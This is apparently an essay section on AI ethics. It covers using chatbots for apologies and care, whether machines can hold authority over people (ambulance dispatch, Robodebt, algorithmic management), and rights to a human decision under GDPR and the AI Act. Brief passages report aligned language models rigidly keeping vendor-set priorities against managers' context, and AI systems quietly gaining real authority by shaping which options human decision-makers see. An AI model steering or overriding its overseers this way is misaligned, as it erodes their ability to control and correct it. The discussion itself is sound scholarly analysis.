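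The effort put into an apology matters mainly as evidence. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024) argue in *Undermining Mental Proof* that a good apology proves two things when trust is low. An accurate account of the harm shows that the offender understands it, and the effort shows that they value the relationship. A chatbot can produce the account with little effort, so the message no longer proves much about either. They cite a 2023 experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which heavy use of AI made an apology seem less sincere and people less willing to forgive, while help with spelling and grammar did no harm.

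But Teresa may have lain awake over the quarrel for a week and then had a chatbot write what she had concluded. Her sister couldn't distinguish this message from one that took ten seconds, but only in the second case would Teresa have given her no thought. A lack of attention therefore explains the wrong better than a lack of effort. Weirich makes a similar point about thank-you notes, where writing the note is itself an act of appreciation. Battisti is stricter and thinks a person must also take on the burden of carrying out the apology. That seems too demanding for someone who has thought hard but writes badly.

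Concealing the use of AI is a separate wrong. Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, analysed 131 public posts, videos and articles about AI in couples' messages. In one, a wife learned that her husband had used ChatGPT for every card he had given her and for several months of apologies. The most popular comment objected above all to the lying, since he had let her believe he was giving her something he wasn't.

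Disclosing that AI wrote a personal message ends the deception, but the recipient still doesn't get the sender's attention. If Teresa writes "A chatbot wrote this and I haven't read it", her sister will know how little attention Teresa gave her. Wang and Luppi cite an experiment by Fan and colleagues in which a brief disclosure only partly made up for what an intimate message lost through the use of AI. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), a study of 261 people, disclosure generally made writers seem less caring and trustworthy, but the effect was smaller when their own effort remained visible.

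If Teresa has done the thinking herself, she may have little to disclose, just as nobody needs to disclose using a spelling checker. She should mention the chatbot if her sister would otherwise believe something false that matters to her. As the writer, Teresa may underestimate the need to disclose, because readers in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) were more likely than writers to think disclosure necessary. She should also think carefully before pasting her sister's messages into the chatbot, because they aren't only Teresa's to share.

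Using AI together avoids most of these problems. One couple in Wang and Luppi's material kept arguing about chores, so they turned on ChatGPT's voice mode and asked it to explain each of them to the other. They hid nothing, and both took part in the whole conversation.

### How people judge those who outsource

The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* summarises six preregistered studies that Claessens, Veitch and Everett ran with 3,935 British participants. Collins's *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* lists love letters, apologies, wedding vows and a marriage proposal among the personal tasks they compared, and computer code, recipes and schedules among the practical ones. Participants often thought worse of someone who had outsourced a task to AI, and they were harshest about personal messages. They judged the senders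 of those messages to be lazier and less caring, authentic and trustworthy.

The penalty remained even when people disclosed their use of AI. Gonzales, in *Using AI for apologies could cause ‘Canadian Sorry’ to lose its soul*, describes a "best-case" test in which the person used AI only for ideas and feedback and said so. Participants still rated the sender of a personal message as less moral, warm and authentic than someone who hadn't used AI. Using AI in the same way for code and recipes did not lower ratings of morality or warmth. This limited use resembles Teresa's rewritten draft, so the participants seem to have been stricter than even Battisti's argument requires.

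In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues tested whether an AI label makes every kind of message look worse. In the larger of their two studies, 280 people read a message about a neighbourhood event from an imaginary friend called John. Half of them saw a label indicating that AI had helped write parts of it. All of them then rated John's warmth from 1 to 7.

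| John's message | Warmth without label | Warmth with AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

Khadpe and colleagues conclude that the label weakens whatever a message suggests about its sender, so that John seems less warm when he apologises and less cold when he blames. The drops for thanks and apologies were clear, but the small rises for boasts and blame could easily be due to chance. When asked why John had used AI, participants mostly said he needed help with words, and only 9 of their 145 reasons concerned bad character.

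GPT-4 had written all the messages, including those without a label. People therefore liked a machine's apology, and rated John 5.83 for warmth, when they weren't told that a machine had written it.

### Why disapproval doesn't prove a wrong

A reader who trusts a labelled apology less may be reasoning well about weak evidence, but that doesn't show the sender did anything wrong. According to *Why So Serious?* (2024), people who rely on communication aids worry that AI-generated text will make them look unable to communicate or unwilling to try. Anyone who thinks they are lazy for using it is mistaken. A blanket label such as John's would make this worse, because it doesn't distinguish them from people who never read what they sent.

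Disapproval also depends on what people happen to know. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, suggest that a reader who is unsure about a message should average two impressions:

$$I_U = p_H I_H + p_{AI} I_{AI},$$

where $I_H$ and $I_{AI}$ are the impressions the sender would make if the reader knew that a human or an AI had written it, and $p_H$ and $p_{AI}$ are the chances of each. If the impressions are worth 6 and 4 points, and the chance of AI is 30%, the reader should settle on 5.4. In their experiment with 647 Americans, people who received no information about AI judged senders almost exactly as if a human had written everything. Yet 46% of the participants had themselves used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. A sender who admits using AI therefore pays for it, while one who hides it usually escapes, though hiding it is worse.

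The disapproval shows what people expect, and on Battisti's account reasonable expectations help determine what partners owe each other. Someone who has a chatbot write his wedding vows can't plausibly claim he thought nobody would mind. But the disapproval came mostly from strangers judging imaginary people, and couples can agree on different expectations. In Wang and Luppi's material, negative reactions to disclosure far outnumbered positive ones, though one woman whose husband had needed ChatGPT in order to write to her decided it showed he cared.

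### Care for children and the old

Battisti leaves open whether doctors have authenticity-based obligations, but suggests that explaining a diagnosis may differ from comforting a patient. Similarly, at home, tasks that support care differ from the attention that care consists of.

Suppose Teresa spends 12 hours a week looking after her 88-year-old father. She spends nine of them on laundry, shopping, pills and forms, and the other three talking with him. If machines can do the nine hours of work safely, she can delegate it to them, just as she could hire a gardener to mow a lawn. Her father might prefer a machine's help in the bath to hers. A chatbot could talk with him for the other three hours, and he might enjoy it, but it couldn't take an interest in him on Teresa's behalf.

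In practice, the two kinds of care are often mixed. If Teresa and her father mostly talk while she folds his laundry, having a machine fold it may end those conversations, even if nobody meant them to end. Before handing over a task, she should consider what else happens while she does it. The hours she saves could give them more time together, or she could stop visiting him.

A monitor that wakes a parent supports the care of a small child, while listening to the child after a bad day is part of the care itself. A story can be either. An audiobook on a long drive is harmless, but if a machine reads every bedtime story because the parent finds it dull, the child gets half an hour less of the parent's attention each day, and the parent misses a chance to find out what frightens the child.

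Mutual expectations are a poor basis for these duties. A baby has hardly any expectations, and a person with advanced dementia may not know who is visiting. Neither can release anyone from a duty or complain that someone has neglected it. So what Teresa owes her father must depend on his needs and their history together. A parent can't reduce what she owes a child by getting the child used to less.

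People can owe only what they are able to give, so a son who works nights abroad doesn't owe his mother his company every evening. A daughter whose father beat her may owe him no company at all. In such cases a talking machine may be better for the parent than silence, but it only relieves loneliness and doesn't fulfill anyone's duty. Paid carers differ from family because one kind nurse can take over from another. But a care home that left its residents with only machines for company would be giving them no human attention.

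When Teresa's father is dying, a machine can monitor his breathing while she sleeps, and wake her and call a nurse if anything changes. It can't keep him company in her place. He may be unconscious and unable to tell whether she is there, so a test based on what the other person can recognise gives no clear answer. She could still have good reason to be there, because he is her father and he is dying. If her train is late, she hasn't wronged him, and a recording of her voice might comfort him until she arrives.

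## Whether a machine can have authority over people

Some machines give people instructions. An ambulance crew drives to the address on its screen, even if a program chose it and no person checked it. The crew probably has a duty to go, but it is less clear that they would have a duty to obey an instruction on the same screen to stop trying to revive a patient.

### Power, influence and authority

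*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) describes power over people as the ability to shape their lives by affecting their interests, options, beliefs or desires. Influencing what people believe or want is therefore one form of power. Practical authority differs from power in that it brings a duty to obey. A mugger has power over his victim but no authority, and a court keeps its authority over a defendant who has fled abroad.

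Lazar thinks a machine can hold power itself. If it only applies rules its owners wrote, the power is theirs. But if it could act otherwise, and no other agent effectively controls it, he thinks it very likely has power over the people it affects. He counts ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases, and argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) that Claude's developers trained it on vague, overlapping principles and largely left the model to interpret them. Holding this kind of power doesn't require a machine to be conscious or give it a right to be obeyed.

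### Raz's service conception

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one's will to somebody else's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority must help people do what they already have reason to do. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

- **Dependence:** directives should rest on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them.
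- **Normal justification:** people act on those reasons better by trying to follow the directives than by deciding alone.
- **Independence:** the matter is not one where deciding for oneself is more important than getting the decision right.

A legitimate directive gives people a reason to obey and a reason not to act on the considerations against obeying. This is preemption applied to action rather than belief. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who thinks one small slide would do no harm shouldn't weigh that against the rule, because the board has ideally already considered such reasons. But the rule excludes only the reasons within its scope, so a member could still throw an inflatable toy to someone drowning.

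### Sending an ambulance

Suppose that two patients need help and two crews are free. The table shows the driving times in minutes.

| | To the first patient | To the second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Crew A | 4 | 6 |
| Crew B | 5 | 15 |

Two ambulance crews are available for two patients. If crew A goes to the patient nearer to it, crew B has to take the other, who waits 15 minutes. The dispatch system instead sends crew B to the first patient and crew A past that patient to the second, and nobody waits more than six minutes. Crew A can't see why, because its screen doesn't show where crew B is. If crew A treated the order as advice and stopped to help the nearer patient, both crews would arrive at the same house and the second patient would have nobody. The order works only if it replaces the crew's own view about where to go.

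Under Raz's theory, the system seems to have authority here. The crews already have a reason to reach patients quickly, they reach them faster by following the system, and choosing the address themselves has little value for them. As Kirby describes the dependence condition, an authority must itself try to weigh the relevant reasons, and perhaps a program doesn't try to do anything in that sense. But if its designers weighed those reasons when they set its goals, it can still provide the service Raz has in mind.

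The dependence condition does rule out some dispatch systems. For example, an ambulance company might pay a fine whenever a patient waits more than eight minutes, and use a program that minimises fines. Once a patient has waited nine minutes, hurrying no longer reduces the fines, so the program sends the next free crew to somebody else. These orders are based on the company's finances rather than on the crews' reasons for reaching patients, so on Raz's theory they would lack authority however fast the program was.

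Quigley doubts that an authority's usefulness justifies excluding one's own reasons. He argues that an automatic habit of obeying the state that people can break when necessary is likely to produce better results. A crew with such a habit would drive where the screen sent them without debate, but would stop for a man lying in the road. Raz could reply that the man is outside the order's scope, so the two views would often lead to the same conduct.

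### Ordering a crew to stop

Suppose the system also receives data from the crew's heart monitor and predicts survival better than paramedics do. After 20 minutes, it orders the crew to stop resuscitation because it puts the patient's chance of survival below 1%.

The independence condition gives the crew little reason to reject this order, even though stopping is a grave decision. Raz meant the condition mainly to protect people's autonomy, their ability to shape their own lives, and the life at stake is the patient's. The crew could hardly claim that making the decision themselves mattered more than making the right one. The condition has more force on the patient's behalf. If he once told his wife what he would want, his wishes should help to settle the matter, but a program that receives only a heart trace can't take them into account.

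The system also fails the normal justification condition, because the decision involves more than predicting survival. Somebody has to judge how small a chance is worth pursuing, and whether the crew should leave for another patient who needs them. The 1% threshold is a value judgement that the system's designers made in advance. The crew may also notice something the monitor missed, such as a loose lead.

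Even the prediction is hard to check once crews obey it. If the system orders crews to stop treatment 1,000 times and its estimates are right, fewer than ten of those patients would have survived with more treatment. If the true number were 50, no one could tell from the records, because nearly all 1,000 would die after the crews stopped. The service could first test the system by recording its orders without showing them to crews, then counting how many of those patients survived. This would reveal some mistakes, but not those where the crews also stopped too early. Mistakes in dispatch are easier to find because the service can time each journey.

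These obstacles might not last. If a large trial found almost no survivors among patients whose treatment the program would have ended, and the program took account of patients' wishes, it could have authority here too under Raz's theory. A crew might already follow a written rule about when to stop, but they can read the rule, see whether it fits the patient and ring a doctor who will take responsibility for it. Several objections to machine authority concern the loss of these safeguards.

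### Knowing whom to obey

Raz held that "to exist authorities must be knowable" to the people subject to them. Placani argues that this condition is hard to meet, even for human authorities. A person may have reason to act as if an authority were legitimate without having reason to believe that it is. She may have no common scale for comparing the value of acting rightly with the value of deciding for herself. What counts as the right action may also be too vague for her to tell whether obeying has improved her conduct. An opaque machine makes the condition even harder to meet, because people can't examine how it reached its directives.

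The best reply is that people can know how well a system performs without understanding how it works. Raz requires only as much inquiry as the importance of the matter warrants. For dispatch, it is probably enough for crews to compare response times before and after the system was introduced, looking separately at nights, rural calls and days when the network failed.

Kirby helps to explain why knowledge matters even when the results are good. People can do the right thing by obeying an authority they merely fear. But Raz also claims that people who obey still rely on their own judgement, because they have judged whom to obey. A crew that follows a secret system only to avoid dismissal may save just as many patients, but they haven't made that judgement. They couldn't easily judge whether to obey the system's order to stop, even if they tried. The system has no comparable record of success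 for such orders, and there is no obvious way to weigh a better prediction against a patient's right to have his wishes considered.

### Who answers for an order

The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that a person doesn't gain a right to obedience just because others would do better by following his instructions. If Teresa would save more for her retirement by doing exactly what a financial expert told her, ignoring him would be foolish but wouldn't wrong him. On Darwall's view, commands belong to relations in which people make claims on one another and can hold one another to account. On this view, a dispatch program can't command anyone, because it can't resent a crew's disobedience or answer the crew's complaint about a bad order.

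But the authority may belong to the ambulance service, while the program only works out and transmits its orders. Drivers obey a red light without thinking that the light has a right to their obedience. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) likewise holds that authority in law always depends on a legal norm that confers it. A crew that ignores the screen wrongs the service and the waiting patient, not the program.

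This reply meets Darwall's objection only if the service is actually accountable for the orders. Sparrow and colleagues set the same condition for acting on a machine's "assertions". A crew that doubts an order to stop should be able to reach a doctor who has the time and power to reverse it. Nobody is accountable for the order if the doctor can only say that the system has decided.

The institution also has to keep control of what the machine does in its name. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) discusses a trial of GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot powered by ChatGPT that answered questions about British government services. It warns that the arrangement could give OpenAI illegitimate power over people's access to those services. A government's right to govern doesn't cover choices that a contractor made without its knowledge, even if the contractor's system operates under the government's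 name.

### Why accuracy isn't enough

Even an institution that gets good results may lack the right to govern. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) asks what people use power for, how they use it, and who gave them the right to it. Accuracy is relevant mainly to the first question. Lazar's publicity requirement is that reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether those who govern them follow fair procedures and have proper authority.

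In one of Lazar's examples, a town has a program choose 100 special constables at random to enforce its litter rules. The program tells each of them in secret and keeps no record. If one of them orders you to pick up a wrapper that you didn't drop, you can't tell whether she is really a constable. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her authority, even though the program selected her.

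Secrecy can also hide a bad rule. Australia's "Robodebt" system averaged people's income over time and, on that basis, sent thousands of them notices to repay welfare benefits. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging makes it look as though she earned $1,000 in every fortnight she was unemployed. Lazar points out that explaining how the system worked revealed that it used a rule it should not have used. To see this, people needed to know the rule but not the details of the code.

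One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high. A sick person would prefer a poorly understood drug that works to a well-understood one that works less well. Lazar replies that medicine has features that many uses of AI lack: trials can measure the results, and patients have reason to trust their doctors, who also want them to recover. His reply also helps explain the difference between the two ambulance cases. Dispatch is like the drug case, provided the service has no incentive to neglect some patients. The order to stop is different because obeying it destroys most of the evidence that would show whether it was right.

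### Rule by algorithm

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of governance in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can participate in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by limiting both. He thinks people must be able to question the factors a system uses, not just know roughly what it is for, but they don't need to be able to question every technical detail.

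Danaher doubts that having people review the algorithms would solve the problem, because only a few experts could understand them and everyone else would have to defer to those experts. He also admits that rejecting algorithms has drawbacks. Algorithms may find tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, and careful design might make them less biased than officials.

Volkov (2025) replies in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to breaches of people's rights and of the duties that those in power owe them. Volkov doubts that algorithms are subject to such duties in the relevant way. Even if they aren't, the officials who use them still are. The Australian government owed people a fair assessment of their debts whether a clerk or a computer calculated them.

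People can also help set a system's aims without taking part in each decision. Suppose an ambulance service can afford one more vehicle. In the town it would save one minute for each of 900 patients a year, and in a remote valley it would save eight minutes for each of 100. A program that minimises total waiting time would put it in the town, because this would save 900 minutes a year rather than 800. Residents of the valley could reasonably object that they already wait much longer. People at a public meeting could discuss this without understanding the program's code, and the council could then check the waiting times in each area to see whether the program was following the decision.

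This answers Danaher well when people can state the aim clearly and measure the result. It works less well when the machine's judgement largely determines the aim, as might happen if officials asked it to identify "deserving" applicants for housing.

### Control over the options

A system can also control what people do without giving orders. Meta put a boundary of about four feet around each avatar in Horizons, its virtual world, so that users couldn't grope one another's characters. Because users can't break this rule, keeping to it isn't obedience. Lazar extends the idea to an imaginary place, Pre-Emptopolis, where software makes every forbidden act impossible. There would be no commands and no duty to obey, but people could still ask who gave the designers the right to decide which acts to prevent. Raz's theory doesn't directly answer this question, because it concerns directives.

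Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, replies that this kind of control over people's options is older than computers. Until 1974, American women couldn't have credit in their own name. The option wasn't open to them, so there was no command to obey or disobey. Similarly, a bench with armrests in the middle stops people from lying down without ordering them not to. She also notes that people can get around software as they get around laws. When Chinese censors filtered criticism, people filled their posts with the words for "good", "yes" and "correct". Her examples still support Lazar's view that control over options needs justification.

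In ordinary cases the system leaves people a choice but selects which options they see. Suppose the ambulance screen shows three of seven hospitals. The crew chooses among the three, but the program has already ruled out the other four, perhaps including the only one with a free surgeon. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies a distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. A system that proposes the options can gain real authority even if a manager signs off on every decision.

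A machine can gain this authority without anyone granting it, and the people who lose it may not notice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that a system may influence the person who has the right to decide, so what it can cause matters as well as what it is permitted to do. The ambulance service could show crews all seven hospitals and check how often the best one was missing from the list of three. It would learn less from counting how often crews accept a hospital on the list, since they may not know what else is available.

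### Algorithms at work

Algorithmic management means using software to assign, monitor or assess people's work. Danaher describes Amazon warehouses in which an algorithm puts each item wherever there is room, which is apparently more efficient than grouping similar products together. No worker could remember where everything is, so workers filling orders have to follow routes the algorithm plots. They can't sensibly overrule a route, because the system that plotted it also created the layout that makes it necessary.

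On Raz's theory, the software's route may still have authority, because it helps workers do a job they have agreed to do with less walking. An hourly target for items would be different, because it might serve the company's interest in output while hurting the workers' backs. If workers have a duty to meet the target, that duty must come from a fair contract with their employer, and the software's skill at planning routes does not strengthen it.

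Managers can lose control to software too. Park tested whether language models could change their advice when a company's circumstances changed. He gave them 20 management decisions with two options each and varied the context, for example by adding a crisis or pressure from competitors. The models included GPT, Claude and two versions of Meta's Llama, one from before alignment and one from after. Alignment is the training that developers use to make a model follow values such as safety and honesty. The aligned version of Llama was substantially less able to reverse its recommendation than the earlier version, even when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. The commercial models were at least as rigid.

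Park also calculates how hard it is to reverse a strong default. If a model favours one option with probability $p$ under neutral wording, the smallest shift that would bring it to an even split is

$$\kappa = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\bigl(4p(1-p)\bigr),$$

where $\kappa$ is a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. At $p = 0.9$ it is 0.51, and at $p = 0.99$ it is 1.61, about three times as large. A company can change its prompts, but it can't change how far the vendor's training lets the model move.

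Some of this rigidity is useful, because a model that never recommended hiding a safety defect, whatever the prompt, would protect customers from a dishonest manager. The experiments also used invented scenarios, so they don't show how often real managers follow such advice. But in a second set of tasks, in which models ranked the groups affected by a decision, alignment changed whose interests came first instead of making the ranking more even. A company that adopts the model may therefore adopt its vendor's priorities without choosing them.

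If an ambulance service bought a system that favoured some patients over others, and could neither discover nor change those priorities, its crews would in practice be following the vendor's policy. This possibility weakens the claim that the authority always belongs to the institution using the machine. Before crews act on its orders, the service should test the system on cases where the service already knows what its own policy requires, and keep the right to switch the system off.

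## Decisions reserved for human beings

It could be wrong to let a machine sentence a thief or end a patient's life support, even if it has an excellent record and an accountable public body runs it. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built ELIZA, took this view in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, arguing that people ought not to give computers certain tasks even if computers can do them.

### Weizenbaum's claim and McCarthy's reply

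Joseph Weizenbaum's examples of tasks that computers should not do included law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning, according to the University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn't do*. He granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and might even get some of them right. But he objected that they would always do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept", in a passage quoted in *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024). He also argued that because nobody knew how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". His use of "now" implies that this second objection would lapse if somebody built a wise computer, but the first would still apply.

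In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) saw no limit to how intelligent a computer might become. But he thought its intelligence would always be alien to ours in some human affairs, because a computer learns from a different kind of life. He also thought many surgeons end up seeing everyone as an object because they have to treat patients that way while they cut, and he worried that patients treated by a machine might come to see themselves as objects. He refused to call that a cure, noting that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders.

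John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, complained in a draft review (1976) that Weizenbaum's book made extreme statements and later contradicted them. He agreed that computers shouldn't do what nobody should do, but saw no objection to machine psychotherapy if it cured people. In his *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), he answered that lobotomy is no cure if it destroys essential parts of the personality. He considered work on a computer therapist premature, but asked what would be immoral about trying to make one, given medicine's usual tests for benefits and side effects. He disputed the claim that computers must remain alien by citing people who are both deaf and blind, whose views of the world are surprisingly similar to everyone else's.

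McCarthy's demand for tests is reasonable, because a trial could test whether patients had begun to think of themselves as objects. His comparison of a computer to a deaf and blind person is weaker, because that person has been a child, has been afraid and will die. A language model has learned from what prisoners wrote about prison, which is more than Weizenbaum seems to have expected, but it cannot be imprisoned itself. How much that matters depends on what people want from a judge.

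### What a human decision might offer

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq considers several reasons for giving people a general right to have a human decide their case, and rejects them all.

One reason to reserve a decision for people is accuracy, but that reason doesn't apply where machines make fewer mistakes. Huq thinks they often do when there are many similar cases and plenty of past data. After residents objected, Flint, Michigan, gave up a program that was good at finding defective water pipes and went back to relying on people, who found far fewer.

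Somebody must answer for a bad decision, however rare bad decisions become. But a person can answer for a decision without having made it, as an ambulance service answers for its dispatch program. Accountability is therefore a reason to have an official who can explain and reverse the outcome, but not to have a human decide every case.

Many people find it degrading to be sorted by a machine, even correctly. Huq replies that dignity may be a reason to use the machine. A welfare applicant may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger examine her failings, and might prefer a program that can't despise her. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations, which arguments based on human error overlook. Since applicants differ in what they find degrading, an office could respect more of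 them by offering an interview than by requiring one. This reason for involving a person might weaken as people get used to machines, but better accuracy alone wouldn't remove it.

Mercy means giving someone less than the penalty the law allows. Huq thinks it is a poor basis for a right, because nobody is entitled to mercy. Nobody is entitled to win a raffle either, but a person who bought a ticket can complain if the organisers left it out of the draw. A defendant could likewise object to a process that made mercy impossible. Designers could program a machine to shorten sentences for remorse, or at random, but the result would be a more lenient rule or a lottery rather than mercy. When a judge is merciful, someone entitled to act for the public decides not to insist on the full penalty, and more accurate predictions wouldn't entitle a machine to make that decision.

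The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson proposed a further reason in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). A judge who sends a man to prison lives under the same law and could one day be a defendant too. They think this matters in a democracy even if a machine would reach the same verdicts. Benjamin Kuipers, in notes on Weizenbaum's book (1976), made the related point that judges and psychiatrists need to share a culture with the people they serve. The chance of changing places can be remote, since a judge with a secure salary may never need housing benefit. But the argument is about equal standing more than sympathy, so it would still hold however much machines improved, as long as they were not subject to the law themselves.

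### A refused benefit

Huq cites a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil that seems to show why people need a human decision. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was denied federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. Nobody found the error until one conscientious official looked into it.

Huq answers that a reviewer who can correct wrong refusals can also reverse right ones. Undeserving applicants will appeal too, and wealth or education may be a better predictor of who appeals than the merits of the case. If the machine lacks a relevant fact, he would rather fix the machine for everybody, and he fears that correcting cases one at a time delays this. He cites studies in which probation officers made risk scores less accurate by overriding them. He would therefore replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated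 machine decision".

Some invented numbers help to test this. Suppose a benefits office receives 100 valid claims. Human officials would wrongly refuse 12 of them, and a machine would wrongly refuse 8. If half of those 8 people appeal to a person who corrects three mistakes in four, the number still refused is

$$8 - \left(8 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{3}{4}\right) = 5.$$

| Process | Valid claims still refused |
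|---|---|
| Officials, no appeal | 12 |
| Officials, half of those refused appeal | 7.5 |
| Machine, no appeal | 8 |
| Machine, half of those refused appeal | 5 |
| Machine, a person reviews every refusal | 2 |

An all-human process without appeals would leave seven more people without money they are owed. That would be justified only if the process gave them something worth more than the money, or something that the machine with an appeal can't provide. Being heard isn't enough, because people who want a hearing can have one on appeal. Mercy is barely relevant, since these claimants qualify for the money. An official might notice something the form doesn't cover, such as an eviction due on Friday. That would be a real advantage, but the office could count how often it happens, or add a question to the form.

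Some claimants might accept a 12% risk of wrongful refusal instead of a 5% risk in order to have a person decide. It is hard to see why they should be able to impose that choice on everyone else.

The comparison is a little unfair to the officials, though. If people could appeal the officials' decisions on the same terms, the difference would shrink from 7 to 2.5. So on these numbers, most of the improvement comes from the appeal rather than the machine.

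Huq would point out that the table leaves out invalid claims. Suppose there are also 100 invalid claims, the machine rightly refuses 90, half of those claimants appeal, and the reviewer wrongly grants one appeal in ten. Appeals then correct 3 wrong refusals but add 4.5 wrong payments, so the total number of mistakes goes up. But a wrong payment spreads a small loss over all taxpayers, while a family may lose its home because of a wrong refusal. Appeals are worth having if a wrong refusal is more than one and a half times as bad as a wrong payment. Huq's argument is therefore strong against making humans decide every claim, but weaker against the right to challenge a decision, which Kaminski and Urban defend in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021).

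### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". The right applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The article exempts decisions that a contract requires, that other law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. If the exemption is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

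Companies could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee sign whatever the computer produces. Courts have made this harder. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, a woman had been unable to get a loan after a German credit agency gave her a poor score. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In April 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court had treated human involvement in some of Uber's dismissals of drivers as little more than symbolic. In February 2025, in a case about a refused mobile phone contract, the Court of Justice held that people must get an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that a formula alone isn't enough.

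Article 14 of the EU AI Act imposes duties on developers of high-risk AI systems but gives no right to the people affected. These systems include many that public bodies use for benefits and some that assist judges. Developers must design them so that a person can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the overseer must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. The duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and courts, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

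Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes in *The Right to a Human Decision* that Article 22 of the GDPR has failed on every ground offered for it, from accuracy to dignity, and that the law should protect people's agency by other means as well. That conclusion may be too harsh after the SCHUFA ruling, but whether either article helps anyone depends on what the human in the process does.

### Whether the reviewer reviews

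In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, others require that an official keep discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that most research contradicts their shared assumption that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong. London police officers who checked facial recognition matches judged them correct three times as often as they were. Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong.

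A reviewer's working conditions can make approval almost automatic. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for AI to draft rulings on unemployment benefits, cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each draft, but could hardly read the hearing transcript in five minutes. Referees who disagree with a draft also have to revise it and set off an investigation into the discrepancy, when they could simply sign it.

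Reviewers also can't correct mistakes they never see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. If an office sends them only the cases in which the system is unsure, no one checks the system's confident errors.

The rate at which a reviewer agrees with a machine is a poor test of whether a human is making the decision, though some regulators' guidance treats a decision as solely automated if the reviewer agrees too often. If a system is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 98% of the time, but so will a clerk who overrules it at random in one case out of fifty. A better test is to slip in some cases with known errors and count how many the reviewer catches. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of agreements, controlling workloads and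 making reviewers give reasons whether they agree or disagree.

More broadly, Green argues that a nominal reviewer makes a bad system look safe and takes the blame when it fails. He would require an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and then get public approval. Adding a reviewer gives the agency no good reason to trust a system it wouldn't otherwise trust, unless there is evidence that reviewers catch the system's errors.

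### Criminal sentencing

Judges defer to programs less than Green's police officers do. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on programs that predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime, and find little sign that judges rely on these programs too much. In the first randomised trial in real courts, covering 1,891 cases, judges who saw a program's recommendation followed it 70% of the time, but their decisions were no more or less accurate than those of judges who didn't see it.

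Judges who overrule an algorithm don't always improve on it. In one study reviewed by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, some judges did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used the extra information in the file well. Others jailed people for having an address in another state, which is a poor predictor of how they will behave on bail. In another study, by Kleinberg and colleagues, judges in bail cases released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. A simulation suggested that following an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. But for defendants whom judges had jailed, even estimates based on the most comparable cases are guesses, since nobody can observe what those defendants would have done if released.

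The bail decisions in those cases depended on a prediction, but a criminal sentence also expresses how much blame someone deserves. However well a machine predicts crime, it cannot build a track record in judging blame, just as a moral adviser cannot. Huq himself says that machines should not, at present, make decisions with an ethical component. The arguments about mercy and the possibility of changing places also apply fully here, because the court is condemning somebody in the name of people who live under the same law.

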